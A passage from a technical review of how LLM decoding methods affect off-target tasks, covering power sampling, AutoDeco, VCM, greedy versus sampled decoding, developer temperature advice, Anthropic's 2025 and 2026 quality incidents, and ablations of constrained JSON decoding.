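The simple search reproduced nearly all of the maths gain, which supports the argument about how these samplers work. It did worse on GPQA for every model, so two methods that help the target task almost equally can have different side effects. Selecting among complete answers by their average log-probability per token did less harm, with GPQA changes of +3.6, +0.6 and −0.4 points. Even the 3.3-point loss amounts to only six or seven questions.

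Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran Karan and Du's algorithm on harder maths problems. They used two Qwen3 models without instruction tuning and allowed up to 8,192 tokens per answer. Their sampling baseline used temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, which is stronger than plain sampling. They averaged both sampling methods over eight runs and ran greedy decoding once.

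| Competition | Model | Greedy | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B | 16.67 | 10.00 | 9.58 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B | 20.00 | 20.00 | 16.67 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B | 13.33 | 9.58 | 13.75 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-8B | 23.33 | 20.83 | 20.42 |

Greedy decoding scored higher than power sampling in three of the four comparisons and 0.4 points lower in the fourth. A single greedy answer counts for 3.3 points here, so the results are good evidence that power sampling brought no consistent gain, but weaker evidence that greedy decoding is better.

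The outputs partly explain this result. The share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% under ordinary sampling to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text is often highly probable under a language model, so a search for probable text may well favor it. Some of the unfinished responses would have been wrong anyway, so they can't all be added back to the score as correct answers.

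Zhang and colleagues found that power sampling scored 2.4 to 3.5 points higher than ordinary sampling on MATH500 across three models, but the gain was mostly in reliability. With eight attempts per problem, the smaller Qwen model solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once under power sampling and 408 under ordinary sampling.

Zhang and colleagues' rerun differed from the original set-up. They kept Karan and Du's 16 blocks and ten repetitions per block but used a longer limit, so each block would hold 512 tokens instead of 192. The algorithm therefore made fewer attempts to improve each stretch of text. More repetitions might help, but they would take considerably more computing.

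*Decoupled Marginal Sharpening for Training-Free Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split between easier and harder maths. Power-SMC, which the paper compares with its own method, raised MATH500 scores on all three models, by 1.7, 3.7 and 7.2 points, and lowered AIME scores on all three, by 10.6, 8.3 and 5.0. Wang, Deng and colleagues set Power-SMC's strength separately for each model and benchmark, so the AIME losses aren't simply the result of applying a MATH500 setting to a different test. Low temperature alone lowered AIME scores by about six points on two models and by half a point on the third.

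### Gains that carried over to general tasks

*The End of Manual Decoding* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduced AutoDeco, the clearest case of an intervention trained on maths that also helped on other tasks. AutoDeco adds two small networks to a language model and keeps the model's own weights frozen. At every token, these networks use the model's last hidden activations to set a temperature and a top-p value.

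The training data came only from maths. The researchers had their four models solve problems from DeepMath-103K and used rejection sampling to discard solutions that failed a check. They then trained the small networks for 400 steps to give each next token in the remaining solutions a high probability. Ordinary top-p has a sharp cut-off that blocks this kind of training, so they used a gradual one during training.

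The off-target tests covered graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), a harder version of MMLU (MMLU-Pro), programming (LiveCodeBench) and instruction following (IFEval). The table gives changes relative to sampling at temperature 1 without truncation.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | +5.59 | +1.64 | +0.46 | +5.77 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +1.50 | +3.10 | +0.14 | +1.55 |
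| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | +0.14 | +2.13 | +1.28 | +1.29 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.81 | +1.12 | +1.10 | +0.16 |

All 16 changes are positive, although several are tiny. The paper reports an average gain of 4.4 points on general tasks for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, but the average calculated from its task scores is 1.6. That is below the model's 2.6-point gain on maths, so the results don't support the paper's claim that this model gained more on general tasks than on maths.

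AutoDeco scored lower than greedy decoding in three of the 16 cases. With Llama-Nemotron-8B it scored 0.49 points lower on GPQA Diamond and 0.51 lower on IFEval, and with Qwen3-30B-Instruct it scored 0.92 lower on IFEval. Llama-Nemotron-8B's 5.77-point gain on IFEval in the table therefore comes mostly from correcting a poor default, since greedy decoding would have raised the score by 6.28 points without any training.

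Still, no single fixed rule did as well as AutoDeco across all the tasks. Greedy decoding was about 11 points worse than AutoDeco on GPQA Diamond with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Wang, Ma and colleagues also searched for the best fixed settings using the test questions themselves. For Llama-Nemotron-8B, these were a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.9 on one maths competition, but 0.3 and 0.6 on GPQA Diamond. AutoDeco came within a point of these tuned settings.

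This adaptability probably explains why training on maths did so little harm. A fixed strength applies the same change to every question, while AutoDeco can set a low temperature where the model's first choice is reliable and a higher one where it isn't. All eight benchmarks have answers that a program can check, so they don't test whether this ability extends to stories or essays.

### One method at three strengths

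Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Likelihood Trap*, tested one method on open-ended writing, factual questions and maths. Variance-Calibrated Modulation, or VCM, adjusts each token's logit before sampling:

(1 + α) · logit − α · logit without context − α · count · σ

The second term comes from running the model once on an empty prompt. Subtracting it favours tokens that suit the current text over tokens that are common everywhere. The third term penalises repetition by multiplying the number of times the token appears in the last 128 tokens by σ, the standard deviation of the current logits, so the penalty grows when the logits are more spread out. α is the intervention strength.

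With top-p sampling, VCM improved the main score on all three kinds of task. Exact matches on TriviaQA rose from 49.80% to 52.93%, and GSM8K accuracy from 73.92% to 76.65%. On passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, MAUVE rose from 2.81 to 14.71. MAUVE measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles human writing, on a scale from 0 to 100.

Ding and colleagues used a different VCM strength for each task, with α = 0.6 for writing, 0.5 for TriviaQA and 0.1 for GSM8K. Accuracy on GSM8K was highest at values of 0.2 or below, and they warn that stronger settings can disrupt a chain of reasoning. Their GSM8K sweep stopped at 0.5, so it didn't include the writing setting of 0.6. They also used different models, Qwen3-8B for writing and LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct for the other tasks. The three gains show that VCM can help each task when an operator knows the task in advance,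 but not that one setting would help all three.

Testing the two parts of VCM separately produced a loss much like the one from contrastive decoding:

| Version | WikiText, MAUVE | TriviaQA, exact match | TriviaQA, F1 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p baseline | 2.81 | 49.80 | 62.96 | 73.92 |
| Context term only | 1.75 | 44.93 | 61.42 | 74.68 |
| Repetition penalty only | 24.11 | 50.13 | 61.29 | 73.77 |
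| Both | 14.71 | 52.93 | 64.63 | 76.65 |

Used alone, the context term raised the GSM8K score by 0.76 points and lowered exact match on TriviaQA by 4.87 points. The GSM8K gain is about ten problems out of 1,319, which could easily be chance, while the TriviaQA loss is about 73 questions out of 1,500. F1 on TriviaQA, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, fell by only 1.54 points, so part of the loss may come from answers whose wording no longer matched the answer key exactly. Adding the repetition penalty turned the TriviaQA loss into a gain, so testing a component alone doesn't reliably predict the side effects of the full method.

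Ding and colleagues repeated the comparisons with nine samplers and found gains on TriviaQA and GSM8K with all nine. At ordinary temperatures, most of the individual gains were too small to distinguish from chance. The agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than nine independent results would be, because every sampler was tested on the same model and questions.

Much of the writing gain comes from a weak baseline. With top-p sampling, about 81% of the word pairs in Qwen3-8B's WikiText passages were repeats, and VCM reduced this to 59%. On LLaMA-3-8B, where repetition started at 17%, a much weaker setting of α = 0.1 raised MAUVE from 84.07 to 86.62.

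The same paper also tests contrastive decoding, with LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct as the expert and a one-billion-parameter amateur. Combined with five samplers, it raised the exact-match score on TriviaQA by 0.1 to 1.9 points. These gains don't refute the factual loss that O'Brien and Lewis reported, because the baselines differ. The later baseline sampled at random, so contrastive decoding could help by masking improbable tokens. O'Brien and Lewis compared it with greedy decoding, which never picks those tokens.

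### Chosen tasks, tuned settings and few repeats

Recent papers on sharpening concentrate on reasoning. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) repeats Karan and Du's MATH500, HumanEval and GPQA scores for two Qwen models in its main results table. The table leaves out AlpacaEval, the only one of the four benchmarks on which low temperature had caused a loss. Xiao and colleagues name the same three benchmarks for their adaptive version, and Wang, Deng and colleagues use these three and AIME. Such results can show a loss on science questions or code, but not on trivia, instruction following or writing.

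A test on a different kind of question doesn't always show how a decoding method affects tasks it did not target. Yang and colleagues compared a slow and a fast implementation of power sampling on 1,118 questions from MoreHopQA, which require several steps of reasoning about facts. The two scores differed by one question. This is evidence that the fast version is faithful to the slow one, but it doesn't measure the change from an unmodified model.

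*PowerFlow* (2026) sharpens a model's distribution for reasoning and flattens it, with α = 0.5, for creative writing such as poems, stories and jokes. It retrains models, so it isn't a decoding intervention, but it trains them toward the same power distribution. Measuring the side effects would require testing the sharpened model on creative writing and the flattened one on reasoning.

Tuning a method separately for each task can hide its side effects, even when it is tested on a wide range of tasks. Decoupled marginal sharpening, the method from Wang, Deng and colleagues, sharpens the distribution over lines of reasoning and the distribution over final answers by separate amounts. Before sharpening the answer distribution, it adds up the support each answer gets from different lines of reasoning. The method had the highest average score in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, but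 the exponent used to sharpen the answer distribution ranged from 1.5 on HumanEval to 8 on AIME. Even for a single model, Qwen3-4B, it varied between 1.5 and 3.5. An operator serving mixed requests would have to detect the type of question first or accept a compromise setting.

O'Brien and Lewis reused their reasoning setting on two factual tests. They did not tune contrastive decoding for factual recall, so their result measures a side effect. A loss that researchers report for their own method also deserves some extra trust, because they have little reason to look for one, but it could still be due to chance.

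Other changes made alongside a method can be mistaken for its effect. On AIME, decoupled marginal sharpening reserves 128 tokens for the answer, and if the reasoning runs too long, it inserts a marker that ends the reasoning and starts the answer. Standard decoding does neither, and it scored 55.56% on Qwen3-8B. Adding the forced answer stage without sharpening raised the score to 67.78%, and the full method reached 77.22%. More than half of the gain therefore came without any sharpening, probably because fewer responses ended without an answer. Sharpening only the answers also gave 77.22%, so sharpening the reasoning added nothing to the best score in this test.

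The number of repeats varies widely between papers. Wang, Ma and colleagues sampled 128 answers per problem for AutoDeco, while Wang, Deng and colleagues ran each method three times. In their AIME results, the standard deviation between runs reached 7.6 points for low-temperature decoding on one model. Greedy decoding usually gives the same answers on every run, but its score is still uncertain because a different set of questions could have given a different result.

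Baselines also vary between papers. With plain sampling, Karan and Du measured 49.8% for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, while Talwar and colleagues measured 39.0% for the same model and benchmark. At low temperature, they measured 62.8% and 63.1% respectively, so lowering the temperature appeared to add 13.0 points in the first paper and 24.1 in the second. Talwar and colleagues allowed about half as many tokens per answer, which may have cut off more of the rambling answers that plain sampling tends to produce.

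## Sampling settings compared across tasks and in deployed systems

Some studies compare existing decoding strategies across many tasks instead of introducing a new one. Three detailed comparisons, published between 2022 and 2024, used models that are now old, but each tested many methods or models under the same conditions. Developers' documentation and incident reports cover newer systems but provide far less data.

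### The best method changes with the task

Wiher and colleagues objected to single-task tests and ran eight decoding set-ups on translation, summarisation, dialogue and story writing. Five people rated each of 200 outputs per method on an eight-point scale. For translation, the researchers relied on automatic scores such as BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. They also reported the share of stories that ended by repeating a phrase over and over.

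| Method | Translation from German, BLEU | Summaries, rating | Dialogue, rating | Stories ending in repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 40.1 | 3.67 | 4.66 | 98.5% |
| Beam search, 5 drafts | 41.0 | 5.24 | 4.50 | 90.7% |
| Top-k, k = 30 | 27.6 | 4.28 | 4.23 | 0.5% |
| Top-p, p = 0.85 | 29.4 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 5.7% |
| Plain sampling | 17.4 | 1.83 | 3.33 | 0.1% |

Beam search produced the best summaries and some of the best translations, but most of its stories ended in a loop. Raters nearly always ranked the best story from greedy decoding or beam search below the worst one from the sampling methods. Random and non-random methods didn't divide neatly by task, though. Greedy decoding did well at dialogue, and raters preferred top-k and top-p summaries to greedy ones.

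Each task had its own model, such as BART for summaries and a fine-tuned GPT-2 for stories, so some differences between columns may come from the models. Shi and colleagues avoided this problem by running 14 methods on the same Llama 2 models across eight kinds of task. The table shows four of these methods on the 7-billion-parameter model, with and without instruction tuning. In the news test, the model continues an article and the results are scored with MAUVE.

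| Method | GSM8K, base model | News, base model | GSM8K, chat model | News, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 13.9 | 40.1 | 24.8 | 58.3 |
| Diverse beam search | 17.7 | 32.0 | 26.9 | 74.1 |
| Temperature sampling | 16.3 | 95.4 | 25.5 | 83.8 |
| Mirostat | 8.0 | 98.5 | 23.2 | 70.0 |

Diverse beam search is beam search that pushes its drafts to differ from one another. Mirostat is a sampling method that adjusts its cut-off to keep the text about equally surprising throughout. On the base model, diverse beam search scored highest of all 14 methods on maths and lowest on news, while mirostat scored lowest on maths and highest on news.

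On the chat model, diverse beam search beat mirostat on both tests. Instruction tuning had reduced repetition and made the model much more confident in its next token, which leaves a decoding method less to change. Shi and colleagues measured the spread between methods as the standard deviation of the methods' scores divided by the mean. On GSM8K, the spread was 23% for the 7B base model, 6% for its chat version, and 2% for the 70B chat model.

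That trend suggests that users of large chat models would see smaller side effects than those found on small base models. But these chat models didn't write the long reasoning that newer ones do, and in a long answer, an early change in wording has more chances to affect what follows.

Shi and colleagues conclude that non-random methods tend to produce fewer invented facts. The three best methods on FActScore, which measures the share of individual factual claims that are correct, were all non-random. But greedy decoding, which is also non-random, scored 44.7, below four of the six sampling methods, so removing randomness can't be the whole explanation. Contrastive decoding scored 46.1, 1.4 points above greedy decoding. O'Brien and Lewis had found that it caused losses on factual recall, but they used one strength throughout, whereas Shi and colleagues used the best strength for each dataset.

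### The cost of one fixed setting

Shi and colleagues also measured how much each method's performance fell when it had to use one setting for all datasets, as an operator serving mixed requests might need to do. They divided each score by the best score any method reached on that dataset, then averaged the results. Temperature sampling lost 11.59% on the 7B base model and 3.90% on the chat model, while contrastive decoding lost 9.42% and 3.35%, respectively.

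These figures probably understate how much performance an operator would lose with a fixed setting, because the one used here did best on average over the same datasets. They may also exaggerate the differences between methods. The search covered nine temperatures but only two beam sizes, so temperature sampling had more to gain from tuning. Still, frustratingly simple decoding had six possible settings and stayed among the top three methods on the base model with a fixed one. This method penalises tokens that would continue a pattern already in the text. Some of the researchers who ran the comparison had also developed it, so they had a stake in its success.

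The best setting also depended on how the answers would be used. On GSM8K, the chat model's best temperature for single answers was 0.5, but raising it to 0.9 improved the accuracy of majority votes among 20 answers from 34.0% to 36.9%. A higher temperature makes each answer less reliable but makes the attempts more independent, which helps the vote.

Storing a model's weights at lower precision, which operators often do to save memory, can also change the effect of a sampling rule. When Shi and colleagues stored the 13B base model's weights in 8 bits, its GSM8K score barely changed under greedy decoding (28.8 to 28.4) but fell from 30.1 to 16.5 under eta sampling, which drops tokens below a threshold that depends on how uncertain the model is. With 4-bit weights, the eta sampling score was 26.4, so the loss didn't simply grow with compression. A side-effect test on the full-precision model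 could miss a loss like this in the version that users get.

### Greedy decoding against plain sampling

In *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared greedy decoding with sampling at temperature 1 without truncation. They sampled 16 to 128 answers per question, depending on the benchmark, and averaged the scores. The table gives the greedy score minus this average. Arena-Hard consists of 500 technical requests, more than half of them about code, and MMLU-Redux is a corrected subset of MMLU.

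| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MMLU-Redux | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | −0.5 | +4.9 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +5.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | −2.4 | +5.1 | −2.9 | +3.2 | +26.7 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | −0.5 | +1.9 | +2.5 | +1.4 | +12.5 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | −1.0 | +5.8 | +1.2 | +1.9 | +19.1 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | −0.1 | +1.9 | +1.0 | +3.7 | +15.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | −0.9 | +7.6 | +2.7 | +11.5 | +19.5 |
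| Mistral-7B | +2.4 | −0.1 | +1.3 | +3.9 | +11.9 |

Greedy decoding beat sampling in every comparison on maths and code. Sampling did better mainly on AlpacaEval, where it won for six of the seven models. It also did better for Llama-3-8B on MMLU-Redux. The Qwen2-7B result on MMLU-Redux is uncertain because the paper gives the greedy score as 64.4 in one place and 61.0 in another. Greedy decoding leads by 2.7 points with the higher score but trails by 0.7 with the lower one.

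The AlpacaEval losses are small. Repeated sampling runs of the same model typically differed by about a point, and only Llama-3-8B lost much more than that. However, Karan and Du also found an AlpacaEval loss when they lowered the temperature of one model.

Song and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for the exception. One is that AlpacaEval's requests are easier, which fits the data better, though they didn't test it separately. The other is that half of AlpacaEval's requests seek information, but their results on another benchmark, WildBench, don't support this. Greedy decoding scored higher than sampling there on requests for information and advice, by 1.6 to 8.1 points across all three models tested. On creative requests, it was level with sampling for two models and 8.2 points ahead for the third.

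Much of the large advantage on code probably comes from the choice of baseline. A single improbable token can break a program, and truncation removes many such tokens, so the gap between greedy decoding and a sensibly truncated sampler may be much smaller.

Two further tests on Llama-3-8B show how tuning sampling settings for one kind of request could damage performance on another. At a temperature of 1.5, the model struggled with GSM8K and HumanEval but still did relatively well on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. A repetition penalty of 1.2 slightly improved AlpacaEval scores. Maths solutions have to repeat numbers from the question, and GSM8K scores were highest at a penalty of 0.9, which encourages repetition.

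Later results are less favourable to greedy decoding. *EVALOOOP* (2025) measured how many rounds of a repeated programming test models could complete, up to ten. Across 13 models and five runs, models averaged 6.38 rounds with greedy decoding and 6.37 with temperature sampling. These averages could hide gains for some models and losses for others. In the AutoDeco experiments, one model scored much lower on science questions with greedy decoding.

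Greedy decoding is also not fully repeatable. *Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a 7B reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9% under greedy decoding when only the hardware set-up or the number of questions processed together changed. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change a logit. When two tokens are almost tied, this small change can alter which one is chosen and then the rest of the reasoning. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025), from the same study, recommends averaging several sampled runs, or using 32-bit arithmetic for a single greedy run.

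### What developers recommend

Some developers recommend different settings for different uses, which suggests that they don't expect one value to suit every task. DeepSeek's *Quick Start*, written for its V2 models in 2024, and Apidog's *The Temperature Parameter* (2025), a copy of a later version of the advice, list these temperatures:

| Use | 2024 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Code and maths | 0.0 | 0.0 |
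| Data cleaning and analysis | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| General conversation | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Translation | not listed | 1.3 |
| Creative writing and poetry | 1.25 | 1.5 |

The 2024 values, including a temperature of 0 for writing code, applied to DeepSeek's chat model. For its separate coding model, DeepSeek recommended the default of 1.0. The translation setting of 1.3 also seems at odds with the results of Wiher and colleagues, whose translation model did by far the worst with plain sampling. But the same temperature can affect models differently. If a model already gives one token nearly all the probability, even a temperature of 1.3 may change very little.

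Cohere's *Temperature* similarly recommends values below 1 for tasks with a correct answer. It says repetition may mean the temperature is too low, and warns that high temperatures make answers less grounded. Ant Ling's developer documentation recommends low temperature and low top-p for code, maths and factual questions, and a higher temperature for creative writing.

None of this advice comes with scores, so a reader can't tell how much a user would lose by ignoring it. The developers may have based it on careful internal tests or on convention. The advice is evidence of what developers believe and what their customers probably do, but it can't confirm that a side effect exists.

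By 2026, some developers had stopped letting users control some sampling settings. DeepSeek's V4 models reason before answering by default, and according to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, temperature, top-p and the repetition penalties have no effect in this mode, though setting them doesn't cause an error. Moonshot fixes the temperature of Kimi K3 at 1.0 and returns an error for any other value. It fixes the temperature of K2.6 at 1.0 when the model is reasoning and 0.6 otherwise.

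Silently ignored settings can mislead researchers who measure side effects. A researcher could run DeepSeek's model at temperatures of 0 and 1, find no consistent difference, and conclude that temperature is harmless, when both runs had used the same setting. Similarly, for part of 2026, V4 Pro ran requests for low reasoning effort at high effort, though DeepSeek planned to change this in August. With Moonshot, the researcher gets an error message and so knows that the comparison won't work.

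People who run the downloadable version can still choose their sampling settings. FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, a hosting company's copy of the model's documentation, recommends a temperature of 1.0 for all tasks, with top-p at 0.95 for agent tasks and 1.0 otherwise. DeepSeek's earlier recommended temperatures ranged from 0 to 1.5, whereas these recommendations differ only slightly, in top-p.

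### Faults in token selection

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the postmortem, in which Anthropic attributed the problem to three overlapping faults. One fault sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, on August 31.

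The other two faults affected how the system generated tokens. On August 25, a misconfiguration on servers using Google's TPU chips began giving high probabilities to tokens that should rarely appear. According to a third-party summary, *a postmortem of three recent issues*, some users saw Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or syntax errors in code. This fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for a few days and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

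The third fault came from a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chip. It disrupted approximate top-k, a fast search for the most probable tokens, and affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. If this search misses the most probable token, the model can't output it, however high its probability. In the earlier example, losing Canberra would leave Sydney as the most likely answer. Anthropic replaced the approximate search with an exact one to fix the problem.

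Anthropic's evaluations didn't catch the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, according to the company's postmortem (quoted in Willison, 2025). Averages can also hide rare faults. If a fault affects 1% of requests and cuts accuracy on those from 80% to 40%, the overall score falls by only 0.4 points, which would be hard to notice on most benchmarks. Some users would still notice, because the routing was "sticky" and once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too.

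Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and more frequent checks. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one piece of software at a time. A unit test for top-k could run the fast and exact searches on the same logits and compare the tokens they return. That would detect the fault without waiting for it to lower a benchmark score.

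The incident is good evidence that faulty token selection can harm users, but not of how much harm each fault did. According to Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), one fault affected Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4 and another from August 26 to September 5, so a bad answer in late August could have come from either.

### Changed defaults in 2026

Anthropic had another run of complaints in spring 2026, this time about its coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes:

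- On March 4, it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made the program seem frozen. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26, it began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug kept clearing it on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive until a fix on April 10.
- On April 16, it added an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final answers, unless the task needed more. It removed this on April 20.

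Only the first of the three changes is clearly a decoding intervention, since it changed how long the model reasoned. The second removed text that the model needed, and the third changed its prompt. Because each change reached different users on a different schedule, the complaints looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. The complaints were hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback, and internal use and evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first.

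Anthropic had more warning about the effects of the lower effort setting than about the bugs. Its internal tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks, and it judged the trade worthwhile. Users disagreed. The company added notices and a menu to make the setting easier to change, but most people stayed on medium, so a small loss that researchers might accept in an optional setting affected most users once it became the default.

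The word limit is a closer example of the problem of untested tasks. Anthropic tested it internally for several weeks and found no losses in the evaluations it ran. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time to measure each line's effect, using a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A drop on one of many evaluations could be due to chance, but that is less likely when it appears on two models. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

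## Ablations of output-format constraints

Constrained decoding enforces an output format during generation. A request for JSON changes the prompt, as did the word limit that Anthropic added to Claude Code, so its effect on quality isn't a side effect of decoding. Developers often use both at once, so a lower score could come from either. Researchers separate the two with ablations, experiments that add or remove one component at a time. The target of a format constraint is output that a program can read, so accuracy on the question is off-target.

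### How masking changes an answer

Constrained decoding adds three steps before the choice of each token:

1. A parser reads the text so far and works out which tokens could still lead to output that fits the grammar or schema.
2. A mask sets the probability of every other token to zero.
3. The decoder divides each remaining probability by their total, Z, so that they add up to one again.

The usual rule, such as greedy decoding or top-p, then picks a token. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) notes that the method works with any such rule. The parser is harder to build because a token may hold only part of a grammar symbol, or several symbols at once, which *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) calls token misalignment.

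Suppose a form accepts only "Boston" and "New York", and the model's first token is either "Boston" or "New".

| Answer | No mask | With mask | Valid answers rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Boston | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| New York | 10% | 60% | 20% |

The mask doesn't affect the first choice, because both tokens can begin a valid answer. Once the model has chosen "New", the mask allows only "York", so New York gets all of New Jersey's probability. The last column shows how likely each answer would be if the model could discard invalid answers and start again. Boston is four times as likely as New York in that column, but masking makes New York the most likely answer.

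*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example, a grammar that accepts 17 strings of five binary digits, of which only 00000 begins with 0. A model with no preference should produce each string 1/17 of the time, but masking produces 00000 half the time. The paper's correction multiplies each token's probability by the estimated chance that the model would go on to finish a valid output. In the example above, that chance is 1/6 after "New" and 1 after "Boston", which gives exactly the last column. The correction brought outputs roughly four to five times closer to the rescaled distribution than masking did, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. That doesn't guarantee more correct answers, since the model's own preferences may be wrong.

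A schema can also cut off reasoning. If the answer field comes first, the model must answer before doing any working, and later fields can't change that answer. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 17.0% on hard competition problems when its JSON output held only an answer and 58.7% when a reasoning field came first. *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (Lin, 2026) found that requiring a reasoning field before the label raised accuracy on a classification task by 15 to 24 points for models with room to improve.

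### The 2024 study and its critics

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks. The reasoning tasks were GSM8K, tracking shuffled objects, and Last Letter, where the model joins the last letters of four names. The classification tasks included DDXPlus, where the model picks a diagnosis from a list of 49 diseases.

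The models answered in free text, in JSON, XML or YAML on request, or in JSON mode, a setting that makes the output valid JSON. In a two-step version, the model answered freely and then converted its answer to the required format. Tam and colleagues averaged most results over nine wordings of the prompt. These are some of the scores:

| Task | Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
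| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |
| Last Letter | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |
| DDXPlus | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.1 | 55.5 | 51.9 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41.6 | 60.3 | 84.9 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 12.0 | 23.4 | 22.6 |

Tam and colleagues concluded that stricter formats generally harm reasoning more, while classification can benefit because the format narrows the possible answers. The two-step version scored about as well as free text for most models.

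Field order explains some of the worst results. On Last Letter, every JSON-mode reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning. A later test on GPT-4o mini also suggests that stricter constraints don't always lower scores more. On GSM8K, the model scored 94.6% in free text, 87.2% when asked for JSON, and 91.7% under OpenAI's strict schema enforcement. On the other two reasoning tasks, it also scored slightly higher with strict enforcement than when only asked for JSON.

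In *Say What You Mean*, a rebuttal on .txt's website, Kurt found a more basic problem with the prompts. A JSON-mode prompt for Last Letter included the instruction that the model "must use the tool" but no tool name, schema or mention of JSON, whereas the free-text prompt included a description of its format. Kurt also argued that JSON mode isn't the same as strict masking, so the scores in the last column may not measure constrained decoding at all.

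He then rescored one saved set of Llama 3 8B's free-text answers with different parsers. Measured accuracy was 35% with a strict pattern, 57% with the language model that Tam and colleagues used as a parser, and 61% with a more flexible set of patterns. Changing only the parser could therefore create or hide a large apparent side effect.

In Kurt's test, Llama 3 8B scored 73% on Last Letter without masking and 77% with it, using the same JSON prompt in both runs. That is a difference of about six answers out of 150. Kurt's company builds tools for structured generation. His mask also required a four-letter answer, which is more than a format rule. Still, 77% is so far above the 7.6% in the original study that a bad prompt explains the original score much better than JSON itself does.

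### Three kinds of constraint

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, ran a larger ablation on eleven models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and SmolLM families. Ten solved the tasks, and the eleventh only extracted answers. They separated three kinds of constraint:

- Format constraints enforce the structure, such as a JSON object with named fields, and accept any text as the answer.
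- Validity constraints also rule out impossible answers. For Last Letter, the answer must have exactly four letters.
- Reasoning constraints control the working itself, for instance by making it start with "Let's think step by step".

The models either reasoned inside a JSON field, reasoned freely and then wrote a JSON answer, or left the formatting to a second step. For each arrangement, the researchers compared masked and unmasked runs with the same prompt and expected format. Outside AIME, they used greedy decoding and a limit of 600 reasoning tokens. These are some of the Last Letter scores:

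| Model | JSON throughout: no mask | Format | Format + validity | Free reasoning first: no mask | Format | Format + validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 53.6 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 | 35.8 | 43.8 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0 | 8.4 | 9.8 | 54.2 | 55.0 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6 | 75.6 | 79.6 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23.1 | 86.7 | 88.9 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 92.8 |

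Across ten models, two arrangements and two versions of Last Letter, adding the format constraint never lowered the average score. When the models reasoned freely first, the format constraint usually made almost no difference. Validity constraints helped more, by up to 17.4 points. In one case, a model correctly listed the last letters as o, y, a and a but answered "oya", whereas with the four-letter rule it answered "oyaa".

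Nguyen and colleagues also prove that masking can't reduce the chance of a correct answer if the reasoning is already fixed and the correct answer fits the constraint. The masked probability of that answer is

P(correct answer) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T)

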